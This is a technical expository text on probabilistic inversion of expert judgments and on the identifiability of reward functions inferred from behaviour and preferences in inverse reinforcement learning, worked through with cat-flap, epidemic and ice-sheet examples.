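Estimates of extreme quantiles can be much more sensitive to the choice of samples than estimates of the median. Kraan also inverted a model of how strontium moves through the body. For one of its transfer coefficients, the first set of samples gave a 95% quantile of 0.117, while three runs with the extended method gave values between 62 and 77. The median rose only from 0.0025 to between 0.005 and 0.007. An analyst looking only at the median would have had little idea how badly the first set covered the upper tail.

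### Judgments that conflict

Suppose the analyst in the four-sample example has only two of the samples, the one with both outputs low and the one with both high. The two outputs now always agree, so they have the same chance of being high. The experts require 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so no weights can meet both requirements. Fitting the first output gives the high-high sample a weight of 0.8, fitting the second changes it to 0.6, and the next cycle changes it back. The procedure never converges, so the answer depends on when the analyst stops.

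Du and colleagues propose a variant in which the analyst uses the same starting weights to fit each output separately, then averages the results. In the two-sample case, this gives the high-high sample a weight of 0.7. Repeating the separate fits gives 0.8 and 0.6, which still average 0.7, so the weights have settled. They meet neither requirement and miss both by the same amount.

Averaging takes longer when the requirements are compatible. With all four samples, the first round gives a 0.65 chance that the first output is high and a 0.55 chance that the second is. The next round raises these to 0.72 and 0.57. The method also may not find the solution closest to the background. In the two-distance plume example, it met the experts' requirements with a relative information of 0.822, against 0.817 for iterative proportional fitting, a difference too small to matter there. Du and colleagues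 prove that if the requirements are compatible and the method stops changing the weights, the weights meet the requirements. They also prove that the changes keep getting smaller, but not that the weights always converge.

The name PARFUM, short for "parameter fitting for uncertain models", can refer to two methods. Du and colleagues use it for the repeated averaging just described, which they also call iterative PARFUM. In Kraan's thesis it means a single round. A single round usually fails to meet the requirements even when they are compatible, as the figures of 0.65 and 0.55 show. In Kraan's plume example it gave a median width of 3,300 metres at 30 kilometres, where the experts had said 2,820, and almost no correlation between A and B (−0.06). PREJUDICE gave 2,830 metres and a correlation of −0.90. Some of the difference in correlation may arise because the two programs chose their samples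 differently. Kraan's criticism of PARFUM's fit therefore does not apply to the repeated version.

Conflicts are common in practice. Du and colleagues describe a model of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread along a chicken-processing line. For each of three stages, experts had judged six quantities that the model predicts. With 50,000 samples per stage and 50 cycles, neither iterative proportional fitting nor averaging could match all the judgments, and taking more samples did not help. Du and colleagues concluded that the experts' assessments did not really fit the model. Iterative proportional fitting matched the sixth quantity exactly in each stage, because it adjusted that one last, but missed others. They thought averaging worked better but did not measure by how much.

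They recommend iterative proportional fitting when the requirements are compatible and averaging when they are not. I think an analyst who averages conflicting judgments should then go back to the experts or the model, since nobody holds the compromise view.

### Whether the cycle converges

Iterative proportional fitting has been known since 1975 to converge for a finite set of samples and intervals if some reweighting of the samples meets all the requirements. It converges to the one that meets them while departing least from the starting weights. Shi and Estep rely on this result for their computations and add a proof for continuous distributions, where convergence is harder to establish.

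Their proof uses the fact that the relative information of the steps adds up. In the four-sample example, the first step has a relative information of 0.193 and the second 0.020, which add up to 0.213, the relative information between the starting weights and the final ones. In general, the total can never exceed the relative information between the starting distribution and any solution. If this is finite for some solution, the steps must shrink towards zero, and the misfit to each requirement shrinks with them.

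That is not quite enough, because steps that shrink to nothing can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. Shi and Estep therefore add two conditions. The multipliers for each judged quantity must stay below some fixed bound, and the running totals of their logarithms must be uniformly integrable, which roughly means that very rare outcomes cannot dominate their averages. Under these conditions, the distributions converge to the closest solution.

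It is hard to check conditions on an infinite sequence before running it, so Shi and Estep also give a test that uses only the starting distribution. It involves two numbers. The first, η, measures the initial mismatch: it is the difference between the largest and smallest logarithms of the ratio of required to initial probability density. The second, δ, measures how much the value of one output can change the distribution of the others, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if it can change completely. For t judged quantities, the test requires some number B greater than η (not the plume's exponent) for which

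δ ≤ (e^(B−η) − 1) / (e^((t−1)B) − 1)

With two quantities, this requires δ to be less than e^(−η). For example, if the required densities range from half to twice the initial ones, η is ln 4 and δ must be below 0.25. The limit becomes much stricter as the number of quantities grows. Many useful models do not meet this condition. When the other outputs determine all the parameters, they also determine the remaining output, so δ equals 1. The procedure may still converge for such models, but this result does not guarantee it.

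### A simulation with a known answer

Shi and Estep tested the procedure on the formula for radioactive decay, xe^(−θy), where x and y are unknown parameters and θ is a setting that the experimenter controls. They chose a true distribution with two clusters, one centred on (−1, −1) with 70 per cent of the probability and the other on (1, 1) with 30 per cent. In the second cluster, x and y were correlated. They drew 10,000 pairs from the full distribution and computed the output at 12 values of θ from 0.01 to 1. They gave the procedure the 12 output distributions separately, with no information about which outputs came from the same pair.

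It recovered both the clusters and the correlation from a broad starting distribution centred on (0, 0). Using seven values of θ instead of one improved the result noticeably, but using twelve added little more. The seven smallest values gave a cleaner result than the seven largest, which Shi and Estep attribute to the outputs being closer to zero when θ is large. Similarly, asking experts extra questions helps only if their answers depend on the target in different ways.

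They then started from a narrow distribution centred on (4, 4), about seven standard deviations from the main cluster. The weight moved to the right place within a few cycles, but the procedure took 425 cycles to converge, and the result was less accurate, with more spurious features. Shi and Estep call this robust, which seems fair, but the recovery depended on how they chose their samples. They spread the samples over the whole parameter space and used the starting distribution only to set the weights, so there were samples near (−1, −1) with tiny weights that could grow. If they had drawn the samples from the starting distribution itself, almost certainly none would have fallen near (−1, −1) to be reweighted.

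### Forecasting an epidemic

Probabilistic inversion also works when the distributions come from data instead of experts. Shi and Estep applied it to the surge of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 113 US counties that are home to universities and lie far from large cities. For each of the first five weeks from 1 December 2021, they took the distribution across counties of new cases as a share of population. They used the standard SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed. Its four unknowns were the shares of people susceptible and infected at the start, the transmission rate β and the removal rate γ. Shi and Estep gave all four uniform starting distributions, with wide ranges except for the share infected at the start, which they kept between 0 and 0.2 per cent because they expected it to vary little. The weights converged after 79 cycles.

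The average forecast followed the average course of the surge closely. The 90 per cent range also matched the spread between counties for about 40 days, but after that it was much too wide. The real counties had roughly a tenth of their people infected during the surge, while the forecasts ranged from almost none to 60 per cent. Using eight weeks of data instead of five improved the later forecasts considerably.

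Part of the reason is that different parameters can produce the same early growth. While an outbreak is small, infections grow at a rate of about βS − γ, where S is the susceptible share. If S is 0.8, infections grow by about 10 per cent a day both with β = 1 and γ = 0.7 and with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. If the second outbreak starts with half as many infected people, the two also have the same number of new cases at first. Yet the first eventually infects about 19 per cent of the population and the second about 10 per cent. Early data cannot separate such cases, so their relative weights come largely from the starting distribution until later data show the outbreaks slowing down at different points.

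### Antarctic ice loss

Probabilistic inversion has also been used in climate science. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) used it to combine two analyses of how much ice Antarctica will lose this century, as an example of how to bring expert judgment into numerical models in a way others can reproduce.

*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice* (Fuller, Wong and Keller, 2017) applies this method to a simple model of the ice sheet. It starts from a published expert assessment that Antarctica would probably add between 128 and 619 millimetres to sea level by 2100. The assessment did not specify a distribution, so the paper tries a uniform distribution, a normal distribution and a beta distribution that favours the lower part of the range. After inversion, the model's 90 per cent range for the rise was 0.15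 to 0.59 metres with the uniform distribution, 0.14 to 0.55 with the normal and 0.17 to 0.48 with the beta. The choice of distribution for the same expert range therefore changed the upper end by as much as 11 centimetres, which could matter to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

They then added observations, including evidence of sea levels about 120,000 years ago. These hardly changed the forecasts for 2100 but narrowed the estimate of one important parameter, the temperature at which the ice sheet begins to disintegrate rapidly. With the uniform distribution, its 90 per cent range shrank from between −0.4 and 6.6°C to between 1.8 and 5.6°C. The expert judgments alone had constrained the forecast, which the experts had judged, but left this parameter quite uncertain.

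Fuller and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of reweighting a fixed sample, because it copes better with many parameters and with the tails of distributions. This method explores the parameter space step by step and visits more probable values more often. They also treated the experts' distribution as evidence with which to update the background, which can give a different answer from probabilistic inversion. Suppose the background implies a 0.9 chance of a high output, and the experts say 0.5. Probabilistic inversion changes the chance to 0.5. Their update multiplies both 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.5, which leaves the chance at 0.9. The two methods agree only if the background makes all the outputs equally likely, as Du and colleagues prove for a closely related method. For this reason, Fuller and colleagues did not expect to match the experts exactly. Their normal and beta versions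 came close, but the uniform one needed an extra step that discarded some of the samples to improve the fit.

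## What behaviour reveals about a reward function

Probabilistic inversion spreads probability over the compatible set, while identifiability theory describes the set itself.

Consider a cat that goes out through the cat flap whenever it is indoors and then stays in the garden. Suppose its reward at each step depends only on where it is: r_in indoors and r_out in the garden. Which pairs of numbers fit this behaviour? Ng and Russell answered the question for agents that act optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the answer this way: a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

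(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the agent's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore means that no action leads to a higher expected return than the one the policy takes.

For the cat, the condition reduces to r_out ≥ r_in. Rewards of 0 inside and 1 outside satisfy it, as do −5 and 300. Zero for both also fits, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Watching the cat for longer, or in other houses, would never rule this out. Amin and Singh point out that no method can get around the problem. An indifferent cat may behave exactly like one that loves the garden, so a method that always recognised the indifferent cat would have to be wrong about the other.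 Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but observing the cat cannot confirm that it picks the right reward.

Whether the zero reward is a problem depends on the link model. If the analyst assumes that an indifferent cat would wander in and out at random, a cat that stays in the garden is not indifferent. Even then, many different rewards fit the cat's behaviour.

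### Potential shaping

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. It then adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the cat's original reward is 1 for each step that starts in the garden and 0 for each step that starts indoors. Let the potential be 10 in the garden and 0 indoors, and let γ be 0.9.

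| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Go out | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 9 |
| Come in | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

The original reward describes a cat that enjoys being in the garden. The new one describes a cat that gets nothing from being there but loves going out and hates coming in. Both cats behave the same way. Starting indoors, a cat that goes out and stays out gets a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9, under the original reward, and 9 + 0 + 0 + …, also 9, under the new one. A cat that stays indoors gets 0 under both. The second cat can't gain by running in and out to collect the 9 repeatedly, because shaping also takes away 10 when it comes in, and a loss of 10 one step later counts as a loss of 9.

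This works for any potentials and any number of states. Over n steps, shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. These terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run goes on for ever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If it ends, the final state has a potential of zero by definition. Either way, the return from a given starting state changes by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

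### What each kind of demonstrator leaves open

Behaviour can fail to reveal other changes to a reward function besides shaping. Skalse and colleagues identified all the undetectable changes for three common models of a demonstrator, the person or animal whose behaviour the analyst observes. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, which adds an undetectable change they call *S′-redistribution*. It changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose it is dry half the times the cat goes out and raining the other half. A reward of 5 in either weather gives the same average as 20 when it is dry and −10 when it rains, so the analyst can't tell from the cat's choices which is right. If a transition never happens, redistribution can also change its reward to any number.

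| Demonstrator | How it chooses | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes all the best actions in each state and no others | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes better actions more often, valuing each as if it would act perfectly afterwards | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy | Gets a bonus for varied behaviour and plans with that bonus in mind | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |

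The set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is by far the largest when the demonstrator is optimal. The analyst can assign any value to each state, give the best actions the rewards that would justify those values, and give every other action any reward below what would justify them. This permits shaping and redistribution, but also changes such as multiplying every reward by 1,000. A noisy demonstrator reveals more because its mistakes carry information. An optimal cat goes out whether the garden is slightly or vastly better, whereas a noisy cat goes out more reliably the better the garden is. The analyst can infer how much better the garden is only if the noise has the assumed form and strength.

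The table also assumes that the analyst knows the whole policy. An analyst who only watches the demonstrator learns nothing about rewards in places the demonstrator can't reach. If an optimal demonstrator avoids places it could reach, the analyst can infer little more than that they weren't worth a visit.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for the compatible set of a maximum-entropy demonstrator when the reward depends only on the state and the action. Pick any function v that gives each state a number. Exactly one reward function then makes the observed policy π optimal and v the value of each state:

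r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the size of the bonus for varied behaviour, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all next states. The behaviour determines the first term but gives no information about v. The cat has two places and two actions, so there are four unknown rewards, but its behaviour supplies only two numbers, the probabilities of using the flap when indoors and when in the garden. That leaves two numbers undetermined, v(indoors) and v(garden).

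Economists had met the same problem when inferring preferences from choices over time, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. Behaviour stays the same exactly when the change in reward comes from shaping, from altering the reward for steps the demonstrator never takes, or from both. Some researchers pick one compatible reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses a least-squares rule. This gives the estimation a definite goal, but the chosen reward may not be the demonstrator's.

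### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues reduce this to one condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) the result that the analyst wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of rewards. In other words, rewards that the data can't separate must all give the same result.

If the analyst observes a noisy cat and wants a robot that acts optimally in the same house, the condition holds, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes which actions are best. If the analyst observes an optimal cat and wants to predict how often a noisy one would stay indoors, the condition fails, because the optimal cat never shows how much better the garden is than staying indoors. The condition also fails if the analyst wants to know whether the cat enjoys the garden or only the act of going out.

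According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that act successfully. The ambiguity affects these aims differently. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator can use a false reward as long as it helps the imitation. Someone trying to learn what a person wants needs the inferred reward to be true.

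### Moving to a new environment

A reward that works perfectly in one environment can fail badly in another. Suppose someone sets the flap to "in only", so that a cat pushing it from indoors stays where it is. An analyst who had inferred the shaped reward and recorded it by state and action would have a reward of 9 for pushing the flap from indoors. A robot trained on this recorded reward would come in from the garden, for a reward of −9, and push at the locked flap for ever. Under the recorded reward, this plan is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, while staying in the garden is worth 0. Under the cat's original reward, the plan is worth 1 and staying in the garden is worth 10.

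The analyst could instead attach rewards to the transitions that actually happen. Shaping would then be harmless in every environment with the same discount factor, because the shaping terms still cancel. But in the old house no cat ever pushed the flap from indoors and stayed inside, so the data place no limit on the reward for that transition, and the inferred reward could still be 9.

Redistribution causes trouble even when nothing new can happen. If the cat moves somewhere that is dry 80 per cent of the time, rewards of 20 for dry weather and −10 for rain average 14, while rewards of −10 for dry weather and 20 for rain average −4. Both pairs averaged 5 in the old climate. More extreme pairs with that same old average can produce any average in the new climate. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, then for any chosen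 average, some reward function that fits the old data gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The result relies on rewards that may depend on the next state. An analyst with good reason to exclude such rewards avoids the problem of redistribution, but still faces the problem of the locked flap.

An advantage often claimed for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward will carry over to new situations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give reason to doubt this when all the behaviour comes from one environment. They generated small random environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and simulated an expert's behaviour in them. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, they tested each method on 1,000 others. The worst shortfall in return was 0.24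 for an agent trained on the inferred reward and 0.20 for one that simply copied the expert. (These figures are for a set of environments that differed unevenly. In a more evenly varied set, copying also did better, by 0.15 to 0.18.)

### Watching the same agent under different conditions

Behaviour under a different discount factor can remove the ambiguity from shaping, though more behaviour from the same environment can't. Suppose the cat's discount factor changes to 0.5. The changes in the cat's table would again be undetectable only if some pair of potentials produced them with this new factor. Staying indoors changed by 0 and staying in the garden by −1, so the potentials would have to be 0 and 2. But those potentials change going out by +1 and coming in by −2, while the changes in the table are +9 and −10. The two rewards therefore predict different behaviour, and the analyst can tell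 them apart. The same argument rules out every pair of potentials except equal ones, which add the same constant to every reward.

Observing the cat in a different environment can also distinguish the two rewards. With the flap set to "in only", a noisy cat with the original reward has no reason to push it and would push about half the time, while a cat with a reward of 9 for pushing would push nearly all the time.

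Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two maximum-entropy agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments. They call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a shaping change with its sign reversed, so the condition says that no interesting change is undetectable in both places. If it holds, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

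Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the cat with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix has rank 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues found that a grid of 100 squares also passed the test, either with two discount factors or with two levels of random error in the agent's movements. In both cases they recovered the reward from simulated experts.

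Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data. If the cat's second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the potentials that match the changes for staying put would change the reward for going out by +8.1 and for coming in by −9.1. These are so close to +9 and −10 that the analyst would need very precise measurements of the cat's behaviour to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to small errors. Rolland and colleagues give a margin that the test must clear when the analyst has only estimated the transition probabilities.

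A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. An agent with one step left considers only the immediate reward and the final reward, while an agent with ten steps left also considers where each action will lead. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour until a known deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward for each action does not change over time, the analyst knows the final reward, and the environment meets two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must divide its time between the states in enough independent ways.

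### Rewards that no environment reveals

Some parts of a reward function remain hidden no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. For example, a farmer's choices can show that she plants more when she expects rain, but not how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because she can't make the sun shine.

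An analyst who only wants to predict what an expert will do in a new environment may not need to identify her reward function. Rolland and colleagues also have a test for this. Behaviour in two environments is enough to train an optimal agent for a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tried it on a grid of 400 states where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing more revealed nothing further about it. The inferred reward also produced the right policy under a new pattern. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

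Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, random changes in productivity made the reward unidentifiable (the matrix had rank 552, and the test requires 799). Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. This left only three unknown weights, and behaviour in two environments determined them exactly. If the firm also cared about something else, such as its reputation, the method would still produce three weights, with none for reputation.

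### Choosing which environments to observe

An analyst who can choose the environments may need only a few. Amin and Singh describe an experimenter who can build any environment she likes and observes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. She first pairs the states and lets the agent choose which of each pair to stay in. Each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. For all the remaining states at once, she offers a choice between staying in that state permanently and a gamble that leads to either the worst or the best state, adjusting the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. With 100 states, seven environments find the best, seven find the worst, and seven more place the rewards of all the others to within 1 per cent of the range between the worst and best rewards. The units and the zero point remain arbitrary,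 because an optimal agent behaves the same if every reward doubles or rises by 5.

Real experimenters have less freedom, but they may be able to move some walls. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. The experimenter can find out which by adding walls that make x much further away than y. In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with rewards from 0 to 10, even the best method that used a single maze typically got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

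Villin and colleagues consider an experimenter who has a fixed list of environments and a noisy expert. Their method starts by going through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it repeatedly selects the environment where a demonstration should add most to what earlier ones revealed. They prove that, once this phase is under way, the shortfall in return in any environment, on the list or not, is at most roughly

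C / N + bias

where N is the total number of demonstrations and C depends mainly on how many independent features of the reward the listed environments can reveal. The bias comes from features that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. It is zero for the listed environments, and no amount of further demonstrations from the list will reduce it elsewhere.

They tested the method on 100 random mazes of 49 squares. The version that skipped the initial round did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did after 100. The full method, which the proof covers, caught up after about 60. The program often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These were useful because the expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. The simulated experts followed the assumed link model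 exactly, so the results show how much the choice of environment matters when that model is right.

Choosing well also matters when someone is teaching an agent. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity. Their method first selects environments that rule out different rewards and then selects the feedback to give in each. With a budget of five items of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, since one demonstration counts against every alternative the demonstrator could have taken. (With unlimited feedback, comparisons did better.)

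Other recent work uses several agents instead of several environments. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool behaviour from agents with different rewards, on the assumption that those rewards are mixtures of a few shared components. No single agent then has to visit every state, as long as others do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives conditions under which a finite number of imperfect demonstrators is enough to rule out every reward under which the best behaviour would fall short of optimal by more than a chosen amount. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when agents respond to each other, watching a single fixed pair of policies can fail to reveal even how one player would best respond to a change in the other's policy.

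### People who change their minds

All the theorems so far that involve discounting assume that it is *exponential*, with the same factor γ for every step. Psychologists and economists have found that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Someone who discounts like this may make a plan and then abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

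Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results one step later has a reward of 30. With k equal to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, at the start, which is better than going home for 0. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so she would rather go home. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan. A *naive* one buys the membership and never exercises. A *sophisticated* one foresees this and doesn't buy it. An analyst who sees someone go straight home therefore can't tell whether she dislikes the gym or foresees that she wouldn't exercise, unless the link model specifies which type of person she is.

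Even an analyst who knows the type and the exact discounting rule cannot detect certain forms of potential shaping from the behaviour of noisy versions of naive and sophisticated people, and the undetectable form differs between the two types. More seriously, Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of any of the three types may not determine which policy would be best for the same person under exponential discounting. In almost any environment where every run ends after a limited number of steps, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but a different optimal policy. The only exception is when the exponential factor γ equals the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away.

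Suppose a woman is choosing between running an errand and going home, which is worth 0.5 to her, and she gives tomorrow's rewards half the weight of today's. One possible reward function gives the errand 0 today and 0 tomorrow. Another gives it −1 today and 2 tomorrow. She values the errand at 0 under both, so she goes home either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the errand would be worth 0.8 under the second function, and she ought to do it. An assistant that wanted to correct for her impatience would need to know which reward function was hers, and it could not learn that from watching her make this choice.

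## What preferences reveal about a reward function

The assistant could instead ask the woman whether she would mind doing today's part of the errand on its own. She won't care if the errand means nothing to her, but she will object if today's part is worth −1 to her. Questions can separate things that always come together in behaviour, but how much the answers reveal depends on how people arrive at them.

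### The favourable case

Suppose an overseer sees whole courses of events, understands them and chooses between them by the logistic rule. If she prefers A to B with probability p, solving the rule for the returns gives

G(A) − G(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

With unlimited answers, the analyst knows p for every pair, and therefore every difference in return. The analyst can set the return of one course of events to zero and work out all the others from it. If the true return of that course was 50, every return will be 50 too low. A policy's expected return is the average of the returns it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so every policy's expected return will also be 50 too low, and the same policy will still be best.

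For example, if β is 1 and the overseer prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and A to C 88 per cent of the time, the differences in return are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If C's return is 0, then B's is 1 and A's is 2. If the analyst doesn't know β, all the differences could be larger or smaller by the same factor, which again leaves the best policy unchanged.

The overseer should now prefer B to C 73 per cent of the time. If she does so only 60 per cent of the time, no set of returns fits her answers and the link model is wrong. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that the values of ln(p/(1 − p)) must add up to zero around every cycle. At 73 per cent they do, because the values are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A. Passing this test does not prove the link model right, because an overseer who always leans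 towards concise answers can also pass it. The analyst will then mistake this bias for part of the return.

Skalse and colleagues work out what such answers leave undetermined in the reward function. Comparisons of complete courses of events still permit potential shaping if all starting states have the same potential. These comparisons rule out redistribution between possible results, because the overseer can compare going out in dry weather with going out in the rain. Comparisons of clips of any length rule out shaping as well. The overseer can compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of zero, so the answers determine the reward for every possible step.

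Real data cover only some pairs of options. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the comparisons must connect all the options before the analyst can put them on one scale. If overseers compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the analyst could add 100 to every poem's score and the scores would fit the answers just as well.

### Errors reveal the size of a difference

Mistakes are informative here too, as they were with the noisy cat. An overseer who never made mistakes would always prefer A to B and B to C, whether the returns of A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0. We could therefore learn only the order of the returns from her answers, not how far apart they are.

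The size of the gap matters when actions have uncertain results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risky action's average reward is 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and -0.5 if it is worth 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. In both cases, an error-free overseer who compares the results prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, so her answers can't show which action is better.

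In theory, a logistic overseer's answers can reveal the size of the gap between two results as well as their order, because she errs less often when the gap is larger. With a β of 1, she would wrongly prefer the safe result to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. Nobody is going to collect enough answers to measure such low error rates directly, though comparisons with results in between would help. Her errors must also follow the assumed rule. An overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time, however large the gap, reveals only the order, as does one who never errs.

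The analyst can also ask the overseer to choose between the gamble and the safe result. An error-free overseer will take the gamble if the win is worth 11 and refuse it if the win is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of preferences between gambles determines the returns up to an added constant and a choice of unit, even if the overseer makes no errors.

Rankings of answers also fall short when a system has to answer many different questions. Two people may agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about which questions matter most. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that rankings can't identify the best system a developer can build, because improving one kind of answer may make another worse. Asking people how much they would pay for each improvement supplies the missing information.

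### Summed reward and regret

When overseers compare short clips, the usual model linking preferences to reward assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, two clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, since the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the crash comes after the first clip ends, but most people would probably prefer the second.

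They propose that people instead judge *regret*, how far each action fell short of the best one. The regret of a step is the best return achievable from the current state, minus the best return still achievable once the agent has taken the action. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes to a destination five steps away. A clip of two steps towards the destination has a regret of 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, the van is seven steps away and will need nine steps in total instead of five, so the regret is 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so under the summed-reward model the overseer is equally likely to choose either. Under the regret model, she prefers the clip heading towards the destination 98 per cent of the time.

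Knox and colleagues then ask which model would reveal more if people followed it. Their definition assumes an overseer who follows the model and compares every pair of equally long clips infinitely often. The analyst looks for the reward function and discount factor that best fit the overseer's answers. They call the model identifiable if every best fit has the same optimal policies as the true reward function, whatever the environment and the length of the clips. This is weaker than requiring the compatible set to have only one member.

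Summed reward fails the test. If we add 2 to the van's reward for every step, it gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, and the best policy is to drive around for ever and never arrive. Yet the summed reward of every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips, and the overseer's answers, stay the same. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing clips of different lengths, since a three-step clip would gain 6 rather than 4. Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed reward failed badly in tasks of this sort unless they added a fix. They suspect that this failure is partly why researchers so often make every run of a task the same length.

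An analyst can learn every best action in every state from the preferences of an overseer who judges regret, even if the overseer makes no errors. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is one of the best available, so the overseer ranks these clips above all others. In the gambling example, if the win is worth 11, an error-free overseer who judges regret prefers both the win and the loss to the safe result, because both came from the right decision.

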